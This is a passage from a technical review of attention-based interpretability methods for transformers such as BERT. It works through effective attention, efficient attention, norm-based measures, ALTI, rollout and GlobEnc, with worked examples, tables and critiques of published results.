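| SNLI | 65.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Yelp | 85.7 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia | 95.7 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 97.9 |
| Sogou News | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| AG News | 87.0 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 61.6 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| Amazon | 88.7 | 92.4 | 90.7 | 92.5 |

Neither change lowers accuracy on any dataset. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain from wide values may come from the additional parameters.

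Models with a key dimension of 1 succeed on these tasks, which suggests that the tasks can be done with very simple attention, like the news datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped. With one-number keys, each score is the product of two numbers, $q_i k_j$, so every token in a text ranks all the tokens in the same order or in the reverse order. A head this limited can't link verbs to their objects, which some of BERT's heads can do. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured only accuracy and uniqueness, so their results don't show whether weights that are closer to unique explain the predictions better.

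### Reading the weights and inferring them

Uniqueness matters most when someone has to infer a hidden quantity from its effects. Bhardwaj and colleagues take the term "identifiable" from the study of models whose parameters researchers estimate from data, where several sets of values may fit equally well. For a given text, a trained model computes exactly one set of attention weights, and anyone with access to the model can record them instead of inferring them. In the running example, the output of 0.10 came from 0.15 − 0.05, and this account of the calculation is still correct even though 0.35 − 0.25 also equals 0.10.

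Wiegreffe and Pinter make a related point when they write that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention weights can be an explanation without being the only one. They argue that if an explanation only has to be a plausible account of the prediction, other accounts are no objection. If it has to be faithful, they accept that alternative weights are a problem, and they conclude that their own adversarial models should make people cautious about looking to attention for the one true account.

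Non-uniqueness does refute the general claim that different weights would have produced a different output, but many narrower versions are true. Suppose the weight on token 2 in the running example falls by 0.05. If token 1 gains all of it, the output falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If token 3 also loses 0.05 and token 1 gains 0.10, the output stays at 0.10. A claim about what would have happened with less weight on token 2 is therefore incomplete until it specifies how the other weights change.

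Naim and Asher nevertheless argue that faithful explanation requires uniqueness. On their account, a property *A* of an input explains a prediction if the input has *A* and the model would have predicted something else without it. Testing this requires a range of alternative cases and a measure of which are most similar to the actual one. If the cases are different sets of attention weights and many give the same prediction, the actual weights weren't necessary for it, so by this test they don't explain it. They propose efficient attention, which removes a part of the weights that has no effect on the output.

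Naim and Asher's own example shows why it may be too strict to require that a weight be necessary for the prediction. A film review may contain several favourable passages, and a high weight on any one of them may be enough for a positive prediction. No single passage's weight is then necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them helps explain the prediction. Naim and Asher accept that this kind of overdetermination may be harmless in text classification, but they think a large set of very different weights leaves people wondering what the cases have in common.

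The definition also doesn't require full uniqueness. It concerns the most similar cases in which *A* is absent, so a distant set of weights with the same prediction need not matter. Naim and Asher set a stronger condition, that any two sets of weights that differ by more than a small tolerance lead to different predictions. Weights may fail this condition even when a head's output determines them uniquely. Different weights then give different output vectors, but a two-class prediction reduces each vector to a single number, which can be the same for both.

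### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still disagree, often because they address different claims. Mondal and Jagtap treat Jain and Wallace's alternatives as evidence against reading attention plots as faithful causal explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise cites identical or near-identical predictions from different weights as evidence that a model's output doesn't uniquely identify its attention. Kadem and Zheng conclude more narrowly that seeing one pattern doesn't prove the model needed it, so researchers have to intervene to find out. Their conclusion is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether a trained model could have produced the alternatives.

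On the other side, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) claims a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation of a model's inner workings. Mondal and Jagtap's verdict makes it hard to speak of a consensus, unless "explanation" means only a true description of one step in the calculation. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) defend a view close to this narrower one in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. They consider attention weights a justified part of an explanation when the goal is "architectural faithfulness", which means using mechanisms known to be central to the model. They also say that the weights don't directly determine how much each token contributes to the output, and they combine the weights with gradients.

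*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, relies on Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between "an" and "the" explanation. It also removes the sentences with the highest attention scores to check how the predictions change. But removing a sentence takes away its content as well as its attention weight, so a changed prediction is evidence that the sentence mattered, not that the prediction depended on this particular pattern of attention.

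## Effective attention and other ways to remove the part that has no effect

When many sets of attention weights give the same output, one remedy is to subtract the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. Brunner and colleagues proposed this alongside their proof and called what remains effective attention.

### Computing effective attention

Any row of attention weights $\alpha$ is the sum of a part in the left null space of *T* and a part perpendicular to that space. Multiplying the first part by *T* gives zero, so the second part, $\alpha^\perp$, produces the whole output. This second part is the effective attention:

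$$\alpha^\perp = \alpha - \text{proj}_{\text{LN}(T)}\,\alpha, \qquad \alpha^\perp T = \alpha T$$

Sun and Marasović spell out the calculation for one head:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of *T*.
2. Select the directions with a singular value of zero, which span the left null space.
3. Take the dot product of the row of weights with each selected direction, multiply the direction by the result, and add up these vectors. The sum is the projection onto the left null space.
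4. Subtract the projection from the row, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other row.

In the running example, the direction (0, 0.71, −0.71) has a singular value of 1.41, while (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71) have singular values of zero. The dot products of the attention weights (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) with the last two directions are 0.80 and 0.14, so the projection of the weights onto the space spanned by those directions is (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). Subtracting this projection from the weights leaves effective attention of (0, 0.05, −0.05). The output is still 0.05 × 1 + (−0.05) × (−1) = 0.10.

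Sun and Marasović use the value matrix *V* in place of *T*. The two matrices have the same left null space as long as the 64 rows of the head's output matrix are linearly independent. Even with this substitution, switching from raw to effective attention roughly doubled the time BERT-base needed for their test data, from 10 minutes 59 seconds to 21 minutes 5 seconds on the largest dataset. They attribute the increase to the decompositions for all 144 heads and the additional matrix multiplications, and suggest analysing only a subset of the data when speed matters.

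Adding up a row's components along the directions with non-zero singular values gives $\alpha^\perp$ directly, and would probably take less computation than using the null directions. For 512 tokens in BERT-base, there are at most 64 directions with non-zero singular values and at least 448 null directions.

Effective attention can depend heavily on the cut-off below which a singular value counts as zero. Suppose the three tokens have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0.001), with the usual weights. The smaller singular value is about 0.0005 times the larger one. Under the rule that Bhardwaj and colleagues use for numerical rank, it counts as non-zero, and effective attention is (0, 0.15, 0.05). With a cut-off of one thousandth of the largest singular value, it counts as zero, and effective attention is about (0, 0.05, −0.05). Token 3's weight changes sign, although the two sets of weights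 give outputs that differ by only about 0.0001.

### What effective attention keeps and loses

Effective attention is the shortest vector of weights that gives the head's output. Any other vector that gives the same output equals $\alpha^\perp + \delta$, where $\delta$ is in the left null space. Since $\alpha^\perp$ is perpendicular to that space, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|\alpha^\perp + \delta\|^2 = \|\alpha^\perp\|^2 + \|\delta\|^2$$

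The norm is smallest when $\delta$ is zero, so effective attention never has a larger norm than the attention weights it comes from. Those weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so their norm is at most 1. Effective weights therefore cannot exceed 1, a possibility that Sun and Marasović mention. They can be negative, though, as in the running example.

There is only one shortest vector, so it depends only on the output and the transformed value vectors. With *y* for the output and $T^+$ for the pseudoinverse of *T* (a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix),

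$$\alpha^\perp = y\,T^+$$

This makes effective attention identifiable even when the raw weights aren't. In the running example, the weights (0.90, 0.10, 0) and (0, 0.55, 0.45) also give an output of 0.10 and have the same effective attention, (0, 0.05, −0.05).

However, effective attention doesn't show which of these weights the head used. Token 1, which works like an attention sink, gets an effective weight of 0 whether its raw weight was 0.90 or 0. Effective attention also changes the tokens' individual contributions. The head added +0.15 from token 2 and −0.05 from token 3, but multiplying the effective weights by the values gives +0.05 from each, so token 3 appears to raise the output when it actually lowered it. Brunner and colleagues describe effective attention as the part of the weights that actually affects the output. This is true of the row as a whole, but an individual effective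 weight may not describe what its token did.

Writing out the pseudoinverse shows where the effective weights come from:

$$\alpha_j^\perp = f(x_j) \cdot g, \qquad g = y\,(T^\top T)^+$$

The vector *g* is the same for every token in the row. In the running example it is the single number 0.05, so the effective weights are 0.05 times the values. A token with a zero value vector gets an effective weight of zero, and tokens with identical value vectors get identical effective weights, even if one of them received almost all of the head's attention.

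The projection can also assign weight to positions that the head could not attend to. In a decoder version of the running example, token 2 can attend only to tokens 1 and 2, with weights of about 0.84 and 0.16. Projecting with all three rows of *T* gives (0, 0.08, −0.08), which assigns weight to token 3 even though it comes later. The correct calculation uses only the first two rows and gives (0, 0.16). A decoder therefore needs a separate projection for each token's available context, so the method requires much more computation for long texts.

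### Measurements on BERT

Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, each up to 128 tokens long. For passages shorter than 64 tokens, effective attention had a Pearson correlation of 1 with the raw weights, because there was no null space to remove. The correlation fell as the passages grew longer.

This confirms the theorem, but the correlation would fall by a similar amount in data with no linguistic structure. For 128 random weights with a mean of zero and random value vectors of 64 numbers, the projection removes half the directions, and the expected correlation is about $\sqrt{64/128} = 0.71$. The fall therefore doesn't show that the removed part had misled anyone.

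Raw attention weights are highest for CLS in the early layers, for the separator SEP in the middle layers, and for periods and commas in the last ones. The peak for SEP disappears in effective attention, as does the sharp peak for punctuation between layers 10 and 12, though periods and commas still generally receive more than CLS or SEP. Brunner and colleagues conclude that the middle layers' attention to SEP is irrelevant to the output.

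The formula for $\alpha_j^\perp$ suggests why the peak disappears. SEP often has a short transformed value vector where it receives large weights, and the dot product of a short vector with *g* tends to be small. The disappearance therefore partly reflects the same short vectors that the norms measure. But calling SEP "irrelevant" goes too far if it means that the head could have done without it, since the weight on SEP still limits how much the other tokens contribute. Brunner and colleagues also don't mention taking absolute values, so large effective weights of opposite sign could cancel in their averages.

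Brunner and colleagues also examine one head in layer 4 on a passage about "military brats", the children of soldiers. The raw weights fall mostly on CLS, SEP and tokens near the one being updated. In the effective weights, attention to CLS and SEP disappears and the rest is more evenly spread. The largest effective weight away from the diagonal links the verb "make" to the pronoun "them", 48 positions away. They point out that the verb has its own object, also "them", and that both pronouns refer to the children.

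The finding is appealing, but the link starts at the verb, not its object, so reading it as a link between two pronouns takes an extra step. Brunner and colleagues warn against extrapolating from this one case. They call it a proof of concept that raw and effective attention can differ in important ways, and ask for further research.

### Five classification tasks

Sun and Marasović took up that request and fine-tuned BERT-base on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. The tasks were to decide whether one text implies another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a passage contains the answer to a question (QNLI), and whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2), and to rate how similar two sentences are (STS-B). They trained the models with ordinary attention and computed effective attention only at test time.

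The comparison of attention maps uses a classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues trained in 2019 on 400 hand-labelled maps. It sorts maps into five types. Vertical stripes mean that most tokens attend to the same few tokens, usually CLS and SEP. Diagonals mean that tokens attend to the same or neighbouring words. The third type combines vertical stripes and diagonals. Blocks mean attention within each of two sentences, and the remaining maps are heterogeneous. The table gives the estimated percentage of each type.

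| Task | Weights | Vertical | Vertical and diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Raw | 27.9 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 45.1 |
| RTE | Effective | 11.5 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 32.6 | 40.3 |
| MRPC | Raw | 31.8 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 3.4 | 39.8 |
| MRPC | Effective | 13.0 | 3.6 | 17.4 | 25.5 | 40.4 |
| QNLI | Raw | 27.9 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 45.1 |
| QNLI | Effective | 5.1 | 3.4 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 46.4 |
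| SST-2 | Raw | 17.6 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 38.5 | 37.8 |
| SST-2 | Effective | 14.6 | 0.8 | 11.5 | 33.8 | 39.4 |
| STS-B | Raw | 35.5 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 50.4 |
| STS-B | Effective | 13.6 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 36.0 | 39.4 |

Vertical stripes become much rarer and blocks more common in every task except SST-2, where both types decline slightly. Sun and Marasović conclude that effective attention disregards the separator tokens and is more likely to show the linguistic features a model uses for its task. (The raw figures for QNLI match those for RTE in four of the five columns and sum to 100.3, so one row may be a copying error.)

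Some of this change may come from the classifier rather than the models. The classifier was trained on maps of ordinary attention weights, which are never negative, so it may sort maps with negative weights unreliably. It also labels more than a third of the raw SST-2 maps as blocks, even though each SST-2 input has only one sentence.

The second reason is padding, the filler tokens that bring short inputs up to a fixed length. Sun and Marasović define the size of *V* by the maximum input length, here 128, instead of the actual length. If *V* includes rows for padding, the projection can move weight from real words to padding. Suppose a text has one word, with value +1 and weight 1, followed by one padding token, with value +1 and weight 0. Effective attention gives each a weight of 0.5.

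The MRPC results suggest that the inputs were padded. In another experiment, Brunner and colleagues used the MRPC development set, whose inputs had 26 to 92 tokens and averaged 58. Without padding, effective attention should equal raw attention for every input of up to 64 tokens, unless its value vectors are linearly dependent. Yet the share of vertical maps fell by more than half, which is hard to explain if only the longer inputs changed.

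Sun and Marasović also measured how much CLS, whose final vector the classifier uses, attends to each type of token in the last layer. SEP was one of the two most attended types by raw weight in every task except QNLI. Under effective attention, it remained dominant only in SST-2, and nouns, pronouns and verbs gained weight. Punctuation also lost weight, but CLS did not.

In their third test, they compared each layer's attention before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most in both raw and effective attention. They treat this agreement as a soundness check, but it gives no reason to prefer effective attention, because the raw weights lead to the same conclusion.

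### Efficient attention

Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher consider this a serious defect because such numbers aren't attention weights in the usual sense. Their efficient attention removes only the part of a row that lies in the left null space of $[T, 1]$ (*T* plus a column of ones), so the remaining weights still sum to 1:

$$\alpha^{\text{eff}} = \alpha - \text{proj}_{\text{LN}([T,1])}\,\alpha$$

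The efficient weights give the same output as the original weights and are unique in the same sense as effective attention. In the running example, the null space consists of the multiples of (2, −1, −1). The dot product of the original weights with this vector is 1.40, and the vector's squared length is 6. Subtracting 1.40/6 = 0.233 times the vector leaves weights of 0.333, 0.383 and 0.283.

| Token | Attention weight | Contribution | Norm of contribution | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
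|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.383 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.283 |

Token 1 has a value of zero but still receives a third of the efficient attention. Brunner and colleagues had considered this variant, which is the shortest vector of weights that gives the output and sums to 1. They decided against it because it keeps components that don't affect the output, and they were unsure how to interpret the result. They also thought the signs of effective weights might be informative.

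Efficient attention is always at least as even as the raw weights, because the projection preserves their average and can only shrink deviations from it. Naim and Asher observe that their efficient weights are close to uniform and suggest that this explains why uniform weights work so well on some tasks. But the projection would make the weights more even whatever the model had learned.

### A counterexample to non-negative weights

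Naim and Asher claim that efficient attention is always a probability distribution, so no weight can be negative. The following check isn't in their paper, but it takes only a few steps. Keep the values 0, +1 and −1 and let the weights be 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Softmax produces these weights from scores of 0, 4.58 and 0. The dot product with (2, −1, −1) is −0.97, so subtracting −0.97/6 times that vector gives

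$$(0.01,\ 0.98,\ 0.01) + 0.1617\,(2,\ -1,\ -1) \approx (0.333,\ 0.818,\ -0.152)$$

These weights sum to 1 and give the same output, 0.97, but the third is negative, so the claim is false. With these three values, token 3's efficient weight is 1/3 minus half the output, so it is negative whenever the output is above 2/3. HAL, a French open archive, lists one version of the paper, from December 2024, and no correction.

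The error is to treat weights as valid because they sum to 1, when they must also be non-negative. One could instead choose the shortest vector among the valid attention weights that give the output, an option that Brunner and colleagues also mention. In the counterexample, this gives 0.03, 0.97 and 0, which still leaves some weight on token 1, whose value is zero. The result is always unique, but finding it requires an optimisation for every row instead of one projection.

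### Experiments with efficient attention

The counterexample doesn't affect the uniqueness of efficient attention, the main subject of the experiments. Naim and Asher tested it on text classifiers with the architecture Wiegreffe and Pinter used. They didn't test transformers but expect similar results there.

The first experiment replaced the raw weights with the efficient ones and compared the predictions. The second computed efficient attention for Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models, which produce different raw weights but similar predictions. The table's first two numeric columns show root-mean-square differences between predictions. The last column shows the distance between two sets of weights divided by the sum of their norms, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.71 for perpendicular vectors of equal length.

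| Dataset | Raw against efficient predictions | Original against adversary's predictions | Original against adversary's efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| AG News | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SST | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

In theory, the first column should be zero, because efficient attention gives exactly the same output as the original attention. Naim and Asher attribute the differences to approximation error, but rounding in 32-bit numbers usually causes errors of around a millionth, not two hundredths. On AG News, switching to efficient attention changed the predictions more than the adversary did. The Gaussian elimination that Naim and Asher used to build a basis for the projection may have lost precision, but the results don't identify the cause.

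The second experiment is less favourable than the paper suggests. Naim and Asher call the differences between the efficient weights negligible when an adversary's predictions are close to those of the original model. For IMDb, where the predictions differ by only 0.03, the distance of 0.33 would correspond to an angle of nearly 40 degrees between two vectors of equal length. The theory doesn't predict a close match here anyway, because adversarial training can change the hidden states as well as the weights.

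In the third experiment, they replaced every weight $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$ and projected the result. The predictions then changed far more, which they take as evidence that different efficient attention leads to different predictions. But the new weights aren't attention weights either. For an average IMDb review of 179 words, they sum to 178 rather than 1 without rescaling, which the paper doesn't mention. A large change in the prediction isn't surprising when the total weight rises that much.

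Changing the architecture is another way to deal with the null space. The wide-value layer of Bhardwaj and colleagues uses value vectors of 512 numbers, so the transformed value vectors of up to 512 tokens can be linearly independent. When they are, raw and effective attention are the same. Wider vectors would allow longer inputs, but unique weights over 32,768 tokens would require value vectors of at least 32,767 numbers in every head. Changing the architecture also doesn't help anyone who wants to analyse an existing model.

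### Effective attention and norms

None of these methods corrects for vector length when the weights are already unique. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (0.001, 0) and (0, 1), with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The vectors are linearly independent, so effective attention leaves the weights unchanged and ranks the first token higher. But the weighted vectors have norms of 0.0009 and 0.1, so the second token contributes more.

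Kobayashi and colleagues make this comparison on BERT in an appendix, plotting each measure's correlation with the raw weights against input length. Unlike effective attention, the norms differ from the raw weights even for short inputs. The researchers therefore regard effective attention as an improved version of weight-based analysis, not as a substitute for norms.

The difference comes from how the two methods treat weak directions. Effective attention keeps a component of the weights in full if its singular value is 0.001 and removes it if its singular value is 0. It shows whether a change in the weights would affect the output, but not by how much. Multiplying all the value vectors by the same invertible matrix would leave effective attention unchanged but could greatly change their norms.

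A token's effective weight also depends on which other tokens are present. In a version of the last example with a third token, whose vector is (1, 0), the weights could be 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01.

| Token | Vector | Attention weight | Effective attention | Norm of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.001, 0) | 0.89 | 0.00001 | 0.00089 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.01 |

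The new token receives only 1% of the attention, but token 1's effective weight drops from 0.9 to almost zero. The new token's vector points in the same direction as token 1's and is much longer, so the shortest solution uses it instead. Without such a vector, even a tiny vector keeps its full weight.

This may help explain a disagreement over CLS. Kobayashi and colleagues found that CLS, like SEP and punctuation, contributes little when measured by norm. In the "military brats" example, attention to CLS also vanished. But Sun and Marasović found that CLS received about as much effective attention as raw attention, both from itself and from other words.

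Sun and Marasović link the result to training, associating SEP with pretraining and CLS only with fine-tuning. That can't be quite right, because BERT also used CLS during pretraining to predict whether the second passage followed the first, as Brunner and colleagues note. Fine-tuning may still have changed the value vector of CLS. Kobayashi and colleagues studied the model without fine-tuning, so their results don't rule this out.

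Both findings could also be correct for the same model. If CLS has a short value vector that points in a direction few other tokens share, its norm will be small while its effective weight stays close to the raw weight. SEP usually occurs twice in an input, so each SEP token is more likely to have a close match. Testing this would require applying both measures to the same model and texts, which Sun and Marasović left to future work.

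## What vector norms leave out

A norm measures the length of a token's contribution but not its direction. Contributions that point in different directions can cancel, so a head can sum several long vectors into a short output. For example, suppose three tokens have the transformed value vectors (1, 0), (−0.50, 0.87) and (−0.50, −0.87), which all have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. If each token has an attention weight of 1/3, each contribution has a norm of 1/3, so the three tokens rank equally by norm even though their contributions sum to zero.

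The running example has a milder version of this problem. Token 3's contribution of −0.05 accounts for a quarter of the total length, even though it lowers the output to 0.10.

### Comparing each contribution with the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replace the norm with a distance. Their measure, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), scores a token by how close its contribution is to the output. With $t_{ij}$ for the contribution of token *j* to the output $y_i$, the distance is

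$$d_{ij} = \|y_i - t_{ij}\|_1$$

The subscript 1 means that the length is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, not the Euclidean length. The score is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ik})}$$

A contribution scores highest when it equals the output, and 0 when it is at least as far from the output as the zero vector is. In the encoders studied, token vectors point in similar directions, while the transformed vectors spread out much more, especially in the early layers. Two contributions of equal length can therefore differ a lot in direction.

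Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, use a simpler measure that keeps the sign:

$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{t_{ij}\cdot y_i}{\|y_i\|^2}$$

These signed shares sum to 1, and a contribution that points against the output gets a negative share. Mickus and colleagues apply the formula to parts of the network, but it works for any vectors that add up to the output.

| Token | Contribution | Norm | Distance from output | ALTI score | Signed share |
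|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.5 |

ALTI attributes the whole output to token 2. The signed shares also show that token 3 contributed in the opposite direction. For the three vectors 120 degrees apart, both formulas divide by zero because the output is zero.

For the word-alignment test in translation, Ferrando and colleagues extended ALTI to cover both the source sentence and the words already translated.

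### Norms are not unique either

Norms don't solve the problem that different weights can give the same output. In the running example, the weights 0, 0.55 and 0.45 also give an output of 0.10, but the contributions are much longer.

| Measure | Weights 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | Weights 0, 0.55, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Norm of contribution | 0, 0.15, 0.05 | 0, 0.55, 0.45 |
| ALTI score | 0, 1, 0 | undefined |
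| Signed share | 0, 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 5.5, −4.5 |
| Effective attention | 0, 0.05, −0.05 | 0, 0.05, −0.05 |

Across all the weights that give this output, the norm of token 2's contribution ranges from 0.10 to 0.55 and that of token 3's from 0 to 0.45. Token 1's contribution is always 0 because its value vector is zero, so norms remove the ambiguity about such tokens. But if all value vectors have the same length, the norms are proportional to the weights and just as ambiguous.

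The second column also shows a weakness of ALTI. Token 2 now contributes +0.55, which is farther from the output (0.45) than zero is (0.10), so it scores 0 even though it is the only token that pushes the output up. The other tokens also score 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. In practice, ALTI also counts the token's own vector, which the layer adds to the attention output, so the scores are unlikely to all be 0. But a long, helpful contribution can still score 0 if other tokens cancel most of it.

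Multiplying each effective weight by the length of its value vector would give a unique measure, here 0, 0.05 and 0.05. But tokens 2 and 3 would get the same score, even though token 2 contributed three times as much as token 3 in the actual calculation. The ordinary norms describe that calculation correctly but can't be recovered from the output.

### The choice of origin

A contribution's length also depends on where the value vectors have their origin. The attention weights sum to 1, so adding the same vector *c* to every transformed value vector only shifts the output:

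$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\big(f(x_j) + c\big) = y_i + c$$

Changing a bias vector elsewhere in the layer by −*c* cancels the shift, so the model gives the same predictions for every text. Mickus and colleagues also show that the value bias has the same kind of effect. The effect of a shift on norms and effective attention can be calculated directly.

Adding 1 to each value in the running example changes 0, +1 and −1 to 1, 2 and 0, and a bias of −1 then restores the output.

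| Measure | Values 0, +1, −1 | Values 1, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the extra bias | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Output after the extra bias | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Norm of contribution | 0, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.30, 0 |
| Effective attention | 0, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.22, 0.44, 0 |
| Efficient attention | 0.333, 0.383, 0.283 | 0.333, 0.383, 0.283 |
| Change in output when a token is masked | +0.40, −0.16, +0.06 | +0.40, −0.16, +0.06 |

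Token 1 goes from the smallest contribution to the largest, although the two models are equivalent. Effective attention changes as well, because the left null space of *T* depends on the values themselves. Efficient attention doesn't change. It removes only weight changes $\delta$ whose entries sum to zero, and for these the shift cancels out:

$$\delta\,(T + \mathbf{1}c) = \delta T + \Big(\sum_j \delta_j\Big)c = \delta T$$

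Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is an advantage of efficient attention over effective attention, but some weights are still negative, and token 1 still receives a third of the attention.

Masking a token also gives the same result in both models, because the remaining weights still sum to 1. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes value zeroing as a score for the whole encoder layer. Value zeroing does depend on the origin. Setting token 1's value to zero changes nothing in the first model but lowers the output by 0.80 in the second.

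Published norm measures already use different origins. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) included the value bias in $f(x)$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, moved it into a separate constant. This seems the better choice, since the bias doesn't depend on the token, but it still doesn't give a unique origin. In a model that normalizes its vectors before attention, the normalization has its own bias. We can move its effect into the value bias without changing any output, but the measured contributions would change again.

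One way to avoid this is to subtract the average value vector of the text before taking norms, as Chen and colleagues did before computing singular values for Qwen3-4B. For both sets of values in the table, this gives contributions of 0, 0.15 and 0.05. But a token's contribution then depends on the other tokens in the text, even if its own weight and vector stay the same.

How much the origin matters in a trained model depends on the size of the shared part. Mickus and colleagues found that in BERT-base, constants of this kind (biases and related offsets) make up as much as 23% of the final token vector by signed share, and outweigh every other component in layer 11. These figures include all the model's biases and the averages that normalization subtracts, so they don't measure the value bias alone.

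### The residual connection and layer normalization

The layer adds the attention output to the token's previous vector (the residual connection), and in BERT it then normalizes the sum. The previous vector counts as the token's own contribution. In the running example, the other tokens' share of token 2's update was 25% by norm. If token 2's previous vector is +1.00, that share falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15 + 1.00), or about 4%.

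Normalization looks harder to split between tokens because it divides by a quantity that depends on all of them. In their 2021 study, Kobayashi and colleagues showed that an exact split exists. If the sum *y* consists of parts $y_j$, then

$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma \;+\; \beta$$

Here *m* is the mean of a vector's coordinates, *s* is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication. The split works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and every part has the same divisor $s(y)$. But this divisor grows when any token contributes a longer vector, which shrinks the contributions of all the others. The formula treats the divisor as fixed, so it doesn't assign that effect to any token.

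The table shows the average percentage of a token's update that comes from other tokens on Wikipedia text. The third row follows Abnar and Zuidema (2020), who assumed that attention and the residual connection have equal influence.

| What the measure counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, by weight | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention, by norm | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention by weight, residual assumed equal | 48.6 | 47.9 |
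| Attention and residual, by norm | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Attention, residual and normalization, by norm | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The estimate of how much tokens take from their context changes far more when the residual connection is included than when norms replace weights. A heatmap of BERT's attention suggests that tokens take almost everything from their context, but in the full attention block the share is less than a fifth. It varies widely, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. In the middle and later layers, the share is higher for masked words (19% to 30%) than for tokens overall (15% to 20%). This makes sense, since BERT has to infer a masked word from its context.

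Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why attention adds so little. First, they estimate that the combined transformation of all heads shrinks a random vector to 0.88 times its length in BERT-base and 0.80 times in BERT-large. Second, large weights often fall on short vectors, such as those of the separator token SEP. In the smallest model, BERT-tiny, the transformation lengthens vectors by a factor of 1.86, and other tokens contribute a 37% share, compared with 15% in BERT-large. They suggest that the small share explains why other researchers could replace many learned attention patterns with uniform ones and lose almost no accuracy.

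Small contributions from other tokens can add up to a large share over many layers. If every layer kept 81.2% of a token's vector and took the rest from other tokens, only about 8% would still come from the token's own position after 12 layers ($0.812^{12} \approx 0.08$). From the second layer on, the vector a layer receives for a token already contains information from the rest of the text, so it is the token's "own" only in a narrow sense.

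### Combining the layers

To trace a prediction back to the input words, a measure has to combine its results from all layers. The usual method is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed for raw weights. It multiplies the matrices of shares, one for each layer:

$$R = C^{L}\, C^{L-1} \cdots C^{1}$$

Suppose that in each of two layers, each of two tokens takes 0.8 of its vector from itself and 0.2 from the other. After both layers, a token's own share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other token's share is 0.32.

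*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) applies rollout to norms that cover most of the encoder layer. The feed-forward block, the second part of a BERT layer, ends with its own residual connection and normalization. *GlobEnc* includes these two steps but leaves out the feed-forward network itself, except for its effect on the divisor in the normalization.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base to classify sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). They then compared each measure's ranking of the input words with a ranking based on the gradient of the correct class's score multiplied by each word's input vector. The table gives the average rank correlations.

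| Measure, combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, residual assumed equal | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, residual assumed equal | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, residual and first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
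| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

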